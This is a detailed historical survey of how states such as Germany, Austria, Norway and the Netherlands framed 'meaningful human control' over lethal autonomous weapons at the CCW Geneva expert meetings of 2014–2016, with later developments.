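# State positions on meaningful human control at the Geneva expert meetings on autonomous weapons, 2014–2016

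## The Geneva expert meetings and the terms in dispute

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that would select and attack targets without further human intervention. Between 2014 and 2016, governments met three times in Geneva to discuss them under a 1980 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The governments had no power to negotiate at these meetings, and much of the discussion was about the phrase "meaningful human control", which a British NGO had introduced in 2013. Many governments began using it. Some found it too vague, and the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard from a 2012 US Defense Department directive.

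### A treaty that moves by consensus

The CCW exists to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or affect civilians indiscriminately, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Governments adopted it on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. The main treaty contains general rules on membership and procedure. The bans and limits are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by wars. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*.

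Any party to the CCW may propose a further protocol at any time, and campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons hoped for a Protocol VI. The parties adopt protocols by consensus, which means that a proposal passes only if no party objects, even if some do not support it. They apply the same rule to smaller decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting on a subject and for how many days.

Campaigners had reason to be wary of this. In 1996 the parties adopted a weak protocol on landmines, and Canada went outside the CCW to launch the talks that created the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Ten years later the parties failed to deal with cluster munitions, Norway also went outside the CCW, and a separate convention followed in 2008. Mary Wareham (2016), coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs, describes both episodes in *Report on Activities*, her account of the third Geneva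 meeting. But a treaty made outside the CCW can lack important states. Boulanin and Grip, in *Humanitarian arms control*, a chapter on the events of 2014 for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that all the main producers and users of cluster munitions had stayed outside the 2008 convention. The CCW's parties include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

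The consensus rule still decides what the CCW does about autonomous weapons. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that in November 2026 the CCW, by then with 128 parties, again failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference instead promised to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled legal status.

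At an informal meeting of experts within the CCW, delegates listen to invited specialists and exchange views, and the chair then writes a report that commits only the chair. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the formal version. A GGE that met in 2011, for example, began by confirming the rules of procedure of a full Review Conference (United Nations, 2011). States also adopt a GGE's report themselves. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the chair of the group that now deals with autonomous weapons told a preparatory committee that the group had adopted its latest report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Such a report is not law, but every delegation has accepted its wording.

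The campaign pressed for a GGE from 2014 onwards. Wareham argued that a GGE would be open to all states, including those outside the treaty, and would have key documents translated into the UN's official languages, as China and others wanted. Thirteen states that had never signed the CCW attended the informal meeting of 2015, so openness was not new. The larger change would be in status, because a formal group is expected to produce concrete results.

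### The 2013 mandate and the three meetings

Governments first debated autonomous weapons together on 30 May 2013, at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva, after Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on "lethal autonomous robots". Twenty states responded. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that wanted the CCW to take up the matter.

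France's ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, chaired the CCW's annual meeting that year. On 11 November he proposed a three-day informal meeting, and by the time the parties adopted the mandate on 15 November they had extended it to four days (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*, 2013). The mandate was to discuss "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" and the questions they raised, so far as these related to the convention's aims. The chair was to report back on his own responsibility, "objectively reflecting the discussions held". The cautious text did not mention human control or a ban, and the phrase "emerging technologies in the area of" meant the parties did not have to agree that such weapons existed or what they were.

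The parties renewed the mandate twice in nearly the same words. Their only substantive addition, in the mandate for 2016 reproduced by UNODA, was that the experts "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" for the Review Conference to consider that December.

| Dates | Chair | States attending | States speaking in the opening exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 May 2014 | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel (France) | 87 | 30 |
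| 13–17 April 2015 | Michael Biontino (Germany) | 90 | 32 |
| 11–15 April 2016 | Michael Biontino (Germany) | 94 | 35 |

The figures are Wareham's, and other observers counted slightly differently. For April 2015, *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (Arms Control Today, 2015) gives 88 countries and *Prohibiting autonomous weapons systems* (Minor, 2015) gives 89. This difference matters less than how few of those present spoke in the opening exchange. By the end of the third meeting, only 67 states had ever stated a view on the subject in an international forum, so high attendance is evidence that states were interested, not that they had taken a position.

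Each meeting opened with general statements, followed by sessions on technology, law, ethics and security. Outside experts spoke first in each session, and delegates then replied or asked questions. Some of the most revealing remarks on human control came in those replies, which delegates often gave without a prepared text.

### The legal vocabulary

Delegates never agreed on a definition of LAWS. Most took them to be future weapons, and at the third meeting 16 states, including the United States, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom, affirmed that none yet existed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, focused instead on the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. *Autonomous weapons* (2014), its statement on the first day of the first meeting, classed any weapon that performed these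 functions independently as autonomous, however simple its software. By that test, some autonomous weapons were already in service in 2014, though they performed narrow tasks against limited types of target in controlled settings.

How LAWS are defined matters for the argument about control. If they are machines of the future, a government can promise to keep humans in control of them without examining its existing weapons. The ICRC wanted governments to examine those weapons and work out how much human control they already considered sufficient. It also questioned the word "lethal". As Boulanin and Grip summarise its objection, whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it and how vulnerable the victim is, so lethality is not a property of the weapon.

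Nobody disputed that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applied to these weapons. Delegates kept returning to three of its rules. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps a commander must take to verify a target and spare civilians. Applying each rule requires judgement about the particular situation. The ICRC reported that participants at its own expert meeting in March 2014 thought it was impossible to program such judgements with existing technology, and unlikely to become possible in the foreseeable future. Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, was less pessimistic, telling the delegates in May that one could assume computers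 would some day be able to tell civilians from combatants.

A weapons review is the legal check that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires of its parties before they acquire a new weapon. The reviewing state must determine whether using the weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances", a phrase repeated in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. Governments that saw no need for a new treaty relied heavily on these reviews. The ICRC wanted more states to carry them out, but told the 2015 meeting that they were no substitute for considering limits at the international level.

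The Martens clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague peace conference, keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in situations that treaties don't cover. Lawyers at the first meeting disagreed about its force. Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy held that it was not a binding rule, while Heyns thought autonomous weapons were exactly the kind of case it was designed for. If Heyns was right, public revulsion at machines that kill could carry legal weight even where a machine obeyed the rules on targeting.

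Supporters of a pre-emptive ban had a precedent inside the CCW. Protocol IV, adopted in 1995, prohibits laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and the parties agreed on it before anyone had used such a weapon. In December 2016 they still welcomed the absence of any confirmed use. Simon-Michel cited the protocol when he closed the first meeting. The parallel is imperfect because a blinding laser can be recognised by the injury it is designed to inflict, and the protocol does not prohibit other military lasers, whereas an autonomous weapon may fire the same missile as a crewed one. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore have to be based on the role people play in the attack, and the delegates had no agreed wording for that role.

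### Where the phrase came from

The NGO Article 36, named after the provision on weapons reviews, was a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In November 2013, as the parties adopted their mandate, it circulated a paper on what governments ought to debate. On the opening day of the first meeting its representative, Boillot (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*, asked governments to reaffirm that people must exercise meaningful human control over weapons. She also asked them to explain how they controlled their existing "automatic" or "semi-autonomous" systems, how their national policies defined human control or its equivalent, and to support an explicit prohibition of weapons that operate without meaningful human control "over individual attacks". She did not say how much control was enough to be meaningful, but proposed that governments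 work that out.

Boillot started from current practice. Militaries already expect people to control when, where and how they use a weapon, as well as its effects. She took this expectation to be implicit in existing law and concluded that states should make it an explicit requirement. A government lawyer could accept her premise but conclude that nothing needed to be added, since the law already required human control.

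### Three questions in one phrase

Boillot's requests combined three questions on which a government might hold separate views: whether people must keep control over the use of force, whether "meaningful human control" is the right name for that control, and whether keeping it requires new law. Delegates often answered all three at once, or answered one without stating their views on the others.

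Participants already disagreed at the ICRC's meeting in March 2014, which 21 states attended. They recognised the importance of human control over selecting and attacking targets, but were less clear about what made such control "meaningful". Some thought IHL sufficient, while others wanted a ban or a new norm that would require meaningful human control and define it.

In a hypothetical case, an ambassador tells the meeting that her country's commanders will never let a machine decide to kill. When a campaigner asks her to endorse "meaningful human control", she declines because the phrase appears in no treaty and nobody has agreed on what "meaningful" adds. Her lawyers prefer to speak of a commander's judgement. She also opposes a new protocol, saying that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already bind her forces and that weapons reviews will identify any system that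 cannot comply. These positions are consistent, and an observer counting state positions could correctly record her as either a supporter of human control or an opponent of the campaign.

The campaign had a reason to keep the questions together. Wareham wrote in *Report on Activities* (2015) that the phrase "simply mirrors our call for a comprehensive ban". A ban sets out what states may not do and a requirement of control sets out what they must do, she reasoned, "but the result is the same". That holds if the requirement covers every attack and if existing law does not already impose it. Many governments that liked the phrase had conceded neither point. By Wareham's count, two-thirds of the speakers in the opening debate of 2015 referred to "meaningful or effective or adequate" human control, but only 18 of the 32 expressed interest in "meaningful human control" as such, and expressing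 interest did not amount to endorsing it.

### The surviving record

The CCW has official summary records only for the final sessions of its Review Conferences and annual meetings, a practice the parties chose to keep in December 2016. The expert meetings have no official record of who said what. The chairs' reports summarize the debate, but each does so in the chair's own name.

The best evidence is what governments wrote themselves. Many handed in their statements, which the UN and Reaching Critical Will have each collected. Reaching Critical Will is a programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which was a member of the campaign. A few governments also submitted working papers: Austria, Chile, Cuba, Japan and Pakistan in 2015, and Canada, France, the Holy See, Japan and Switzerland in 2016. The collections have gaps. UNODA's *Réunion d'experts de 2015 sur les systèmes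 d'armes létales autonomes*, the UN's list for the second meeting, names Brazil, Canada, China, Mexico and Palestine as speakers in the general debate but has no text beside their names.

Wareham's reports for the campaign fill many of these gaps. She worked from the posted statements and from notes that she, colleagues at Human Rights Watch, Harvard law students and the Reaching Critical Will team took in the room, so her accounts include questions and replies that no delegation put in writing. Boulanin and Grip, for instance, write that Israel expressed no position at the May 2014 meeting, but Wareham gives a full paragraph to Israel's argument on the third morning.

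She was also an advocate for a ban, and her classifications reflect this. In 2014 she called the opening statements of Australia, Canada, Russia, Spain and the United States "relatively weak", judging them by their usefulness to the campaign. She also made small errors. She counted 18 interested states in 2015 but named 19, and one of them, Greece, is missing from her list of speakers in that debate. A government's own text, where it survives, is better evidence than her paraphrase, but sometimes there is little other evidence. The UN's list has no Chinese text for any session of the 2015 meeting, and China's remarks that week survive mainly in the campaign's notes.

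## Germany and Austria: two ways of supporting human control

At the first Geneva meeting, in May 2014, Germany and Austria both wanted people to keep control over weapons. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* lists them among five states that strongly supported human control over individual attacks. Germany described what it would do with its own armed forces and treated "meaningful human control" as a useful idea that still needed a definition. But Austria said that weapons without meaningful human control already broke international law, which would make them unlawful for every state.

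### Germany in May 2014

Germany said in its opening statement that it did not intend to have weapons that took life-and-death decisions away from human control. According to Wareham's summary, it called human control "indispensable" and a foundation of IHL, and added that "we cannot take humans out of the loop". In military writing, a person is commonly said to be "in the loop" if the weapon waits for her approval before each attack, "on the loop" if it attacks by itself while she watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if she can do neither. Taken literally, Germany's phrase ruled out only the last arrangement.

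In the ethics session the next day, Germany said that as new technologies appear, people come to accept things they once found unacceptable. It did not want German society to get used to weapons deciding over life and death before anyone had fully considered the ethics. Then it asked the meeting what meaningful human control was. The question was consistent with its use of the word "indispensable" the day before, since a government can be sure that it wants people in control without knowing how much control is enough.

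That afternoon three legal experts told the delegates that autonomous weapons were not inherently illegal. Germany replied that meaningful human control might not be a legal principle, but that the concept could guide states' thinking. It also objected that a state may not use even a lawful weapon in a way that violates the key principles of IHL. For example, a rifle is a lawful weapon, but shooting a prisoner with it is a crime. The soldier holding the rifle can refuse to commit that crime, but there may be nobody in a position to refuse at the moment an autonomous weapon attacks. A finding that the weapon is lawful in general therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved.

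By the last day Germany had adopted the campaigners' phrase. It stressed "meaningful human control" over the decision of life and death, and said it was pleased that the group widely shared this opinion. *Autonome Waffensysteme*, a German account by Sauer and Altmann, two researchers who attended as part of the campaign's delegation, lists Germany among the many states that explicitly wanted such control preserved. That is accurate for the final day, but it omits Germany's earlier doubt about whether the concept had any legal standing.

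There is less evidence that Germany wanted control over individual attacks. Wareham's summaries of the German and Austrian statements do not contain the phrase "individual attacks", which comes from the NGO Article 36. Calling for such control would have been a substantial commitment for Germany. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that people should control each attack and not only the operation as a whole. A commander who sends a weapon to search a valley for a day and lets it choose what to hit controls the operation but none of the attacks. Germany's words about life and death suggest that it would have objected to this, but it did not say so.

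### Would a veto be enough?

Germany came closest to a precise standard in the closing session of April 2015. According to Wareham, it said it would not accept a decision over life and death made "solely by an autonomous system without any possibility for a human intervention", and concluded that "the development or acquisition of LAWS is therefore excluded". Few governments at the meeting made such a firm commitment about their own forces. How much this commitment excludes depends on what counts as a possibility of intervention.

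Suppose a weapon identifies twelve vehicles as targets in one minute and fires at each after five seconds unless its operator cancels the attack. The operator sees only a symbol for each vehicle on a screen and cannot find out who is inside. Read literally, Germany's refusal does not cover this weapon because she can intervene, even if she never cancels an attack and never understands what she is looking at.

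Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates to the third meeting, would not count this as control. They start from the premise that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. They add that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts her to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The operator with a veto has an even smaller part in the attack, because all twelve go ahead if the operator does nothing, whereas no attack takes place unless the person with the button presses it. If pressing the button is not enough, a bare veto cannot be enough either. Sauer and Altmann had reported the same objection in 2014, explaining that the campaign chose the word "meaningful" to exclude mindlessly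 pressing a button in response to information prepared by a machine.

A veto might give the operator meaningful control if she had several minutes for each target, a live picture and the authority to call off the whole mission, because she could then form her own judgement. But her control would be meaningful because of the time and the information, and Germany's condition mentioned neither.

The condition would still have had some effect. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told the 2014 meeting that militaries had two main reasons for taking people out of the loop, the speed of combat and the loss of communications. He asked what an unmanned vehicle should do when its link to the operator fails. Germany's condition would not allow the vehicle to go on making lethal decisions by itself, because nobody could intervene. Germany therefore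 gave a fairly clear answer on lost communications but a weak one on speed, since an attack may be over before an operator has understood it, even if she was technically able to stop it.

Germany can hardly have meant to count the decision to launch as the human intervention, because somebody can decline to launch any weapon and the condition would then have excluded nothing. More plausibly, the 2015 statement set a minimum and left open how much more Germany would require. Germany's final statement of 2014 referred to meaningful control, which suggests that it did want more.

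The scope of Germany's promise not to acquire LAWS also depended on how it defined them. If LAWS are systems in which no person can intervene, the promise lets Germany keep weapons that defend against incoming missiles and fire by themselves when there is no time for a human decision. Sauer and Altmann regard such weapons as automatic because they only carry out actions that people have programmed in advance.

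### Why Germany proposed transparency

In the 2015 session on international law, Germany said it believed LAWS would lack the technical capability to comply with IHL, but it did not propose a prohibition. It suggested that governments use the CCW to make their national weapons review procedures public, and said it was ready to support "the development of a consensus among States for a transparency instrument".

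The proposal fits what Germany had said in 2014. If IHL already forbids the use of a weapon that cannot comply with it, much depends on how carefully states review their weapons, and published procedures would let other governments judge that. Unlike a ban, publishing procedures would not require the parties to settle a definition first, because states can describe how they review weapons in general without agreeing on which ones are autonomous. This reasoning is an inference from Germany's statements, since Wareham's notes do not record Germany explaining why it preferred transparency.

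A foreign government would learn from a published procedure which officials examine a new weapon and what questions they ask, but not whether a particular weapon had passed or how much human control the reviewers had required. The instrument itself would not prohibit anything.

Germany returned to the subject on the last day of the 2015 meeting, which its ambassador, Michael Biontino, chaired. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists two German interventions that day, one on transparency and one on the way ahead. In the transparency intervention, Germany called using the CCW as a framework for national transparency policies a "first step". Sweden was glad to work on such measures, and Poland suggested that the parties look at best practices and controls on transfers.

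Most of the other delegations that responded were doubtful. Wareham records China, India, Belarus and Russia calling the idea premature. Russia did not expect countries developing the technology to be open about it, given the commercial interests. Cuba and Sierra Leone first wanted to know what they were supposed to be transparent about. India warned that talking only about transparency would legitimise the production of the weapons. It also asked why the CCW was discussing them at all if each country was to deal with them through its own reviews.

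Human Rights Watch likewise argued that a mandate limited to transparency and weapons reviews would not be enough, and wanted the parties to start with a pre-emptive ban and meaningful human control. Sarah Knuckey, a Columbia law professor, told the meeting that transparency would help governments base their discussions on evidence, but she also said that transparency alone could not answer the ethical and legal questions.

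When Germany backed a GGE that day, it said the purpose was "to discuss and propose transparency measures". It did not say what would follow this first step, which gave India's warning more force. A government that wanted to develop autonomous weapons could have accepted Germany's entire programme.

### Austria's legal claim

Austria was more cautious at the start of the meetings than at the end. In its opening statement of May 2014, it described a development that was changing warfare "before our eyes" and weapons that would operate with less human control than traditional ones, or with none. According to Wareham, it said that lawyers and roboticists had "serious doubts" whether such weapons could ever comply with the laws of war. It called the search for common definitions "premature", although SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that both Austria and Germany stressed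 the value of a more substantive definition. Austria may have wanted one later, once delegates understood the subject better.

Three days later, Austria was the first state to speak in the closing session. It said that "not everything that is technically possible should be developed", and that weapons without meaningful human control violate IHL. It added that several other delegations had taken the same position. It then called on states to freeze their current programmes and start no new ones.

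Better technology might remove serious doubts about whether a machine can comply with the law. But if the lack of human control is itself the violation, no improvement in the machine can cure it. Showing that it is a violation takes a longer argument, which might go as follows. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions require judgements about a particular situation. The law addresses these rules to people, so a person must make the judgements. A weapon that leaves nobody able to make them therefore prevents its user from obeying the law.

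A critic of Austria's argument could accept every step but the last and say that the commander makes the judgement when she launches the weapon, based on what she knows about the area and how the machine behaves. That may be enough if she sends it against warships in open sea for ten minutes, but if she sends it into a town for a week, she cannot foresee whom it will encounter. The argument is therefore strong against weapons that operate for a long time among civilians, but weaker against those with narrow limits. Austria did not make this distinction, at least in the summary of its statement.

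Austria demanded a freeze, although its view that the weapons were already unlawful implied that states should abandon them. Other governments did not accept that view, and a freeze would have stopped them from building the weapons while the argument continued.

In 2015 Austria submitted a paper titled *The concept of "meaningful human control"*. It was the only one of the five national papers for the second meeting in Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers and other documents submitted to the 2015 CCW Meeting* to have the phrase in its title. Chile wrote about human rights and ethics, while Cuba, Japan and Pakistan set out their views on autonomous weapons more generally.

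At the end of that meeting Austria asked for a GGE because it would provide "a more authoritative basis for the work". Wareham reports that Austria wanted the group to examine legal questions thoroughly, including weapons reviews, the Martens clause and meaningful human control. Germany had also asked for a GGE, but to work on transparency, and that group could have finished its work without deciding whether human control was a legal requirement. Austria's inclusion of the Martens clause matters because the clause might support a requirement of human control even though no treaty used the term.

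Austria was interested in security as well as the law. It had proposed looking at "the consequences on international peace and security", according to a letter that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) sent to Germany before the second meeting. During the session on security that April, Austria asked one of the speakers about offensive and defensive uses of the weapons.

### The rapporteurs' call in 2016

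At the third meeting, Austria drew attention to a report that the UN special rapporteurs on extrajudicial executions and on freedom of assembly had sent to the Human Rights Council in February 2016. Wareham quotes their recommendation: "Autonomous weapons systems that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited."

The rapporteurs were writing about policing, specifically how the authorities should manage public assemblies. IHL applies only in armed conflict, so a police force that used an autonomous weapon against a crowd would be bound by human rights law, which has much stricter rules on killing. By citing the report, Austria added an argument for human control that did not depend on its reading of IHL.

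Austria had now called the weapons unlawful, asked for a freeze and pointed to someone else's call for a prohibition, but it still had not called for a ban itself. Wareham counted 14 states in favour of a ban by the end of the April 2016 meeting, and Austria was not on her list. As an advocate for a ban, she had every reason to include it, so the omission is good evidence. If Austria was right about the law, a treaty would mainly confirm an existing rule, though it would also give governments that denied the rule a text they could sign or refuse.

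Germany made fewer new points in 2016. It was among the states affirming that LAWS did not yet exist. In March, its foreign ministry and the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) had held a workshop on how to define autonomy and autonomous weapons.

### How far apart they were

A third country might deploy a drone that searches a desert for enemy artillery, out of contact with its operators, and destroys only guns far from any civilian. Germany had said it would not acquire such a weapon. It could ask the other country to publish its review procedure, and it could object if an attack broke the rules on targeting, but no attack in this example did. Austria could still call the weapon unlawful, because nobody had meaningful control over it.

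The contrast is only partial, because Germany had called human control a foundation of IHL, which is a statement about the law for all states as well as about German policy. But it hesitated over whether "meaningful human control" was the legal standard. Germany's policy bound no other state, and a later German government could change it without breaking any treaty. Austria's claim, if correct, bound every state, but a state that read the law differently could reject the claim and continue as before.

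### Germany's position since 2016

German politicians later used stronger language. In a coalition agreement, the conservative parties and the Social Democrats wrote, "We reject autonomous weapon systems that are beyond the control of humans", and said they wanted to condemn such weapons worldwide. Völkerrechtsblog's *Where does Germany stand on autonomous weapons?* (2020) found that all parties, along with researchers and campaigners, opposed letting a machine decide to end a human life without human involvement, but still disagreed on core issues. According to Futurism's *No Killer Robots, Please*, a German lieutenant general also said at the Munich Security Conference, "We have no intention of procuring" autonomous systems.

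The question Germany had put to the first meeting remained unanswered at home. *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2019 SWP paper by Dickow and a co-author, argued that if Germany wanted to outlaw these weapons internationally, its government should first define "human control". It suggested that the defence ministry do so in a strategic document. Without a definition, the weapon with the five-second veto could still count as under human control.

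At the CCW, Germany kept looking for wording that everyone could accept. The German Federal Foreign Office welcomed the guiding principles the parties agreed there, which cover human responsibility among other things, as a foundation for regulating LAWS, but said Germany was far from reaching its objective. In a paper for the parties' annual meeting, Germany (2024) said it was paramount that states develop, deploy and use weapons only "within a framework of human control". It saw broad agreement on the substance, "whatever language countries choose" to describe the human element. This is close to its position ten years earlier, when it valued the concept as a guide but doubted that the phrase was a legal principle. In 2025 Germany told the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that it would continue to support the GGE actively, and called on the group's members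 to work towards fulfilling their mandate.

### Austria's position and the General Assembly

Austria has defined its test in more detail. In a statement to the GGE, Austria (2019) called human control, in both a weapon's design and its use, a prerequisite for compliance with international law. It agreed with Germany that the key question was how to ensure human control over critical functions, but it set conditions that the operator with the five-second veto could not meet. Operators must understand the weapon's target profiles, the patterns it treats as targets, and people must be able to retrace and understand the weapon's choices. Austria considered systems unacceptable if they change their own target profiles through learning.

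Austria's reasoning rested partly on the difficulty of collecting accurate information in a war, where the situation keeps changing, communications fail and the parties have reasons to conceal what they know. A system that relies on incomplete or biased data may select the wrong targets, and if it keeps learning, it may multiply the error. A weapons review before purchase would not catch a fault that developed later. In a later revised working paper, Austria therefore asked states to keep reassessing a system, including its machine learning and datasets, throughout research, development, acquisition and use. It also wanted an international framework for regularly reviewing how states carried out prohibitions and positive obligations. Germany's 2015 proposal called only for states to publish their own procedures.

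By then Austria had moved beyond its position of 2016. In August 2018 it joined Brazil and Chile in proposing that the CCW negotiate a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions. The CCW's consensus rule blocked the proposal, and Austria turned to the General Assembly, where states decide by vote. It led the first Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, which passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In it, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Germany voted for it. A second resolution, 79/62, passed a year later by 166 votes to 3 and led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025.

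In November 2025 the First Committee approved another Austrian-led text by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among the five. Austria has shown how many governments want rules on autonomous weapons, but the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states, so it cannot impose rules on the rest.

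## Other supporters in Europe and the Asia-Pacific, and their conditions

Ten other governments in Europe and the Asia-Pacific supported human control over weapons at the Geneva meetings, or at least showed interest in it. Norway, Poland and Japan used the phrase "meaningful human control" to define LAWS, and the Netherlands built a national policy on it. Croatia and Ireland supported it while leaving room for a ban. New Zealand and Sweden cared more about human control itself than about the wording, and South Korea wanted states to agree on terminology before making any decisions. Switzerland thought the debate should start from the tasks that IHL already gives to people.

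### Defining the weapon by the control it lacks

On the first day of the 2014 meeting, Norway described LAWS as weapons that would search for, identify and attack targets "without any meaningful human control", according to Wareham. In 2016 Poland said it preferred to define fully autonomous weapons "in terms of meaningful human control". Japan defined LAWS more specifically, as weapons that would lack such control when identifying a target and deciding to attack, and that would use force against human beings.

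Norway's definition appealed to delegates, probably because it depends on what people can do and not on how sophisticated the software is. It therefore does not go out of date as technology improves. A definition based on technology has to separate autonomous machines from automatic ones, and Ireland was still asking in 2016 how to do that. Norway's definition also makes a ban much easier to argue for, because a government that says people must always keep meaningful human control has already rejected every weapon the definition covers.

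A drawback of Norway's definition is that whether a weapon counts as a LAWS depends on how a state interprets "meaningful". Suppose two countries own the same loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until its software finds a radar to attack. One country says its commander has meaningful control because she chose the area and the hour. The other says nobody has it, because no person sees the target before the explosion. They agree on every fact about the machine and both accept Norway's definition, but they still disagree about whether it is a LAWS.

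The definition also lets a government that believes all its weapons are under meaningful human control renounce LAWS without giving up anything, because it has none. Poland and Japan were among the states that affirmed in 2016 that LAWS did not yet exist. Norway, however, had acknowledged in 2014 that meaningful human control was limited in some existing weapons. If control comes in degrees, the definition needs a threshold, and Wareham's summary does not record Norway proposing one.

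Richard Moyes, of the NGO Article 36, tried to fill this gap at the 2016 meeting. His working definition of LAWS was nearly the same as Norway's, but he also listed what meaningful control requires: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the objective and the context, timely human judgement and action, and a framework for accountability. With this list, the two owners of the loitering munition could argue about something specific, such as whether a six-hour-old report on the area counts as accurate information. Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian speaker on the same day, saw less need to finish the definition, saying that treaty negotiators usually agree on definitions at the end. By that reasoning, it was normal that "meaningful" was still vague in 2016, although the parties had not agreed to start negotiations.

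Poland differed from Article 36 about what people should control. According to Wareham, Poland wanted to emphasise "human control over the decision-making and not over the effects", whereas the NGO wanted both. Poland's emphasis would not address a case in which an officer carefully decides to attack a column of tanks but the weapon then turns towards a bus, though Poland also said that people must remain accountable for the weapons' crucial functions. In 2015 it had called meaningful human control a useful framework for discussion "without any prejudice to the final result", so it had not committed itself to a ban.

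Norway was more worried about the law. It told the 2015 meeting that it was hard to see how LAWS could comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. In 2016 it said that many core rules of IHL "presume presence of human judgment". It also feared that nobody would be responsible for an unlawful attack if people played only a small part in it. In March 2016 the ethics council of Norway's government pension fund, then worth $830 billion, announced it would start monitoring companies that might develop fully autonomous weapons. The council's chair called this "a statement of fair warning".

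Japan said in 2015 that it had no plans ever to acquire autonomous weapons. In 2016 it asked whether there was any need to develop systems that might escape their operators' command. But it also wanted to protect civilian robotics, citing the robots used after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Its definition of autonomous weapons could help with this because it covered only weapons that target humans. It would exclude, for example, a loitering munition that attacked only unoccupied radars.

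### The Netherlands makes control a national policy

Three legal experts told the 2014 meeting that LAWS were not inherently illegal. The Netherlands said this was probably right and asked how international law could recognise the notion of meaningful human control. A year later, Greece asked what legal basis for a prohibition would remain if, "for the sake of argument", LAWS could fully comply with IHL. Greece was uncomfortable with machines making life-and-death decisions, but the only relevant principle it could think of was the Martens clause, which it doubted was specific enough to support a new set of binding rules.

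In April 2016, before states had agreed on an international answer, the Netherlands announced that it did not support the deployment of weapons that lack meaningful human control. It also said that it could not support a moratorium and that existing IHL was sufficient, and it promised to review the policy in five years. These positions are consistent, because a government can hold its own forces to a stricter standard than it thinks the law requires.

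As Wareham summarises it, the Dutch policy covered only deployment, so it would have allowed a laboratory to build a prototype. Germany, by contrast, had ruled out developing or acquiring LAWS. The Dutch policy was strict in another respect, because it could exclude weapons that the Netherlands did not count as LAWS. The Netherlands defined LAWS as weapons that select and engage targets without any human involvement or control. A weapon whose operator presses a button whenever a computer prompts her would fall outside that definition, but the policy could still exclude it because her control might not be meaningful.

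The Netherlands planned to use weapons reviews to put meaningful human control into practice. Its review committee already considered ethical, technical, social and political questions as well as legal ones. In 2016 the Netherlands proposed a guide to best practices that would include meaningful human control over the deployment of autonomous weapons. *Laws for LAWS* (Acheson 2016) reports that it suggested such control could be a test in the reviews. This partly answered the Dutch question of 2014. If reviewers must reject any weapon that its operators cannot meaningfully control, the requirement works much like a legal rule in that country, even though no treaty contains it.

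A review normally takes place before a country buys a weapon, but control depends heavily on how people use it later. Reviewers might approve the loitering munition for attacks on warships far from land, and a commander might then send it over a city. At the campaign's event during the meeting, speakers pointed out that most countries carried out no reviews, and that the others used different methods without international oversight. According to Acheson, they also objected that a review cannot guarantee that a system will behave the same way in all circumstances. The Netherlands' proposals addressed part of this criticism, since it wanted the best practices to cover deployment and had suggested in 2015 that a GGE look at peer review of national procedures.

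### Croatia and Ireland leave room for a ban

Croatia said at the 2015 meeting that a prohibition of weapons without meaningful human control "should not be something unthinkable". On the last day, it added that the parties should not lose sight of a future legally binding instrument. It did not ask for one, but it already used "meaningful human control" to describe what a ban would cover.

Ireland was more cautious. Wareham groups it with Croatia among the states that said a prohibition must remain on the table, but the Irish words she quotes are weaker. Ireland noted that the CCW exists to regulate or ban weapons whose effects "trouble the conscience of humanity", a reminder that a ban was possible. It also said that the decisive question might be whether these weapons were acceptable under the principles of humanity "and if so, under what conditions", which suggests that it had not settled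 on a ban.

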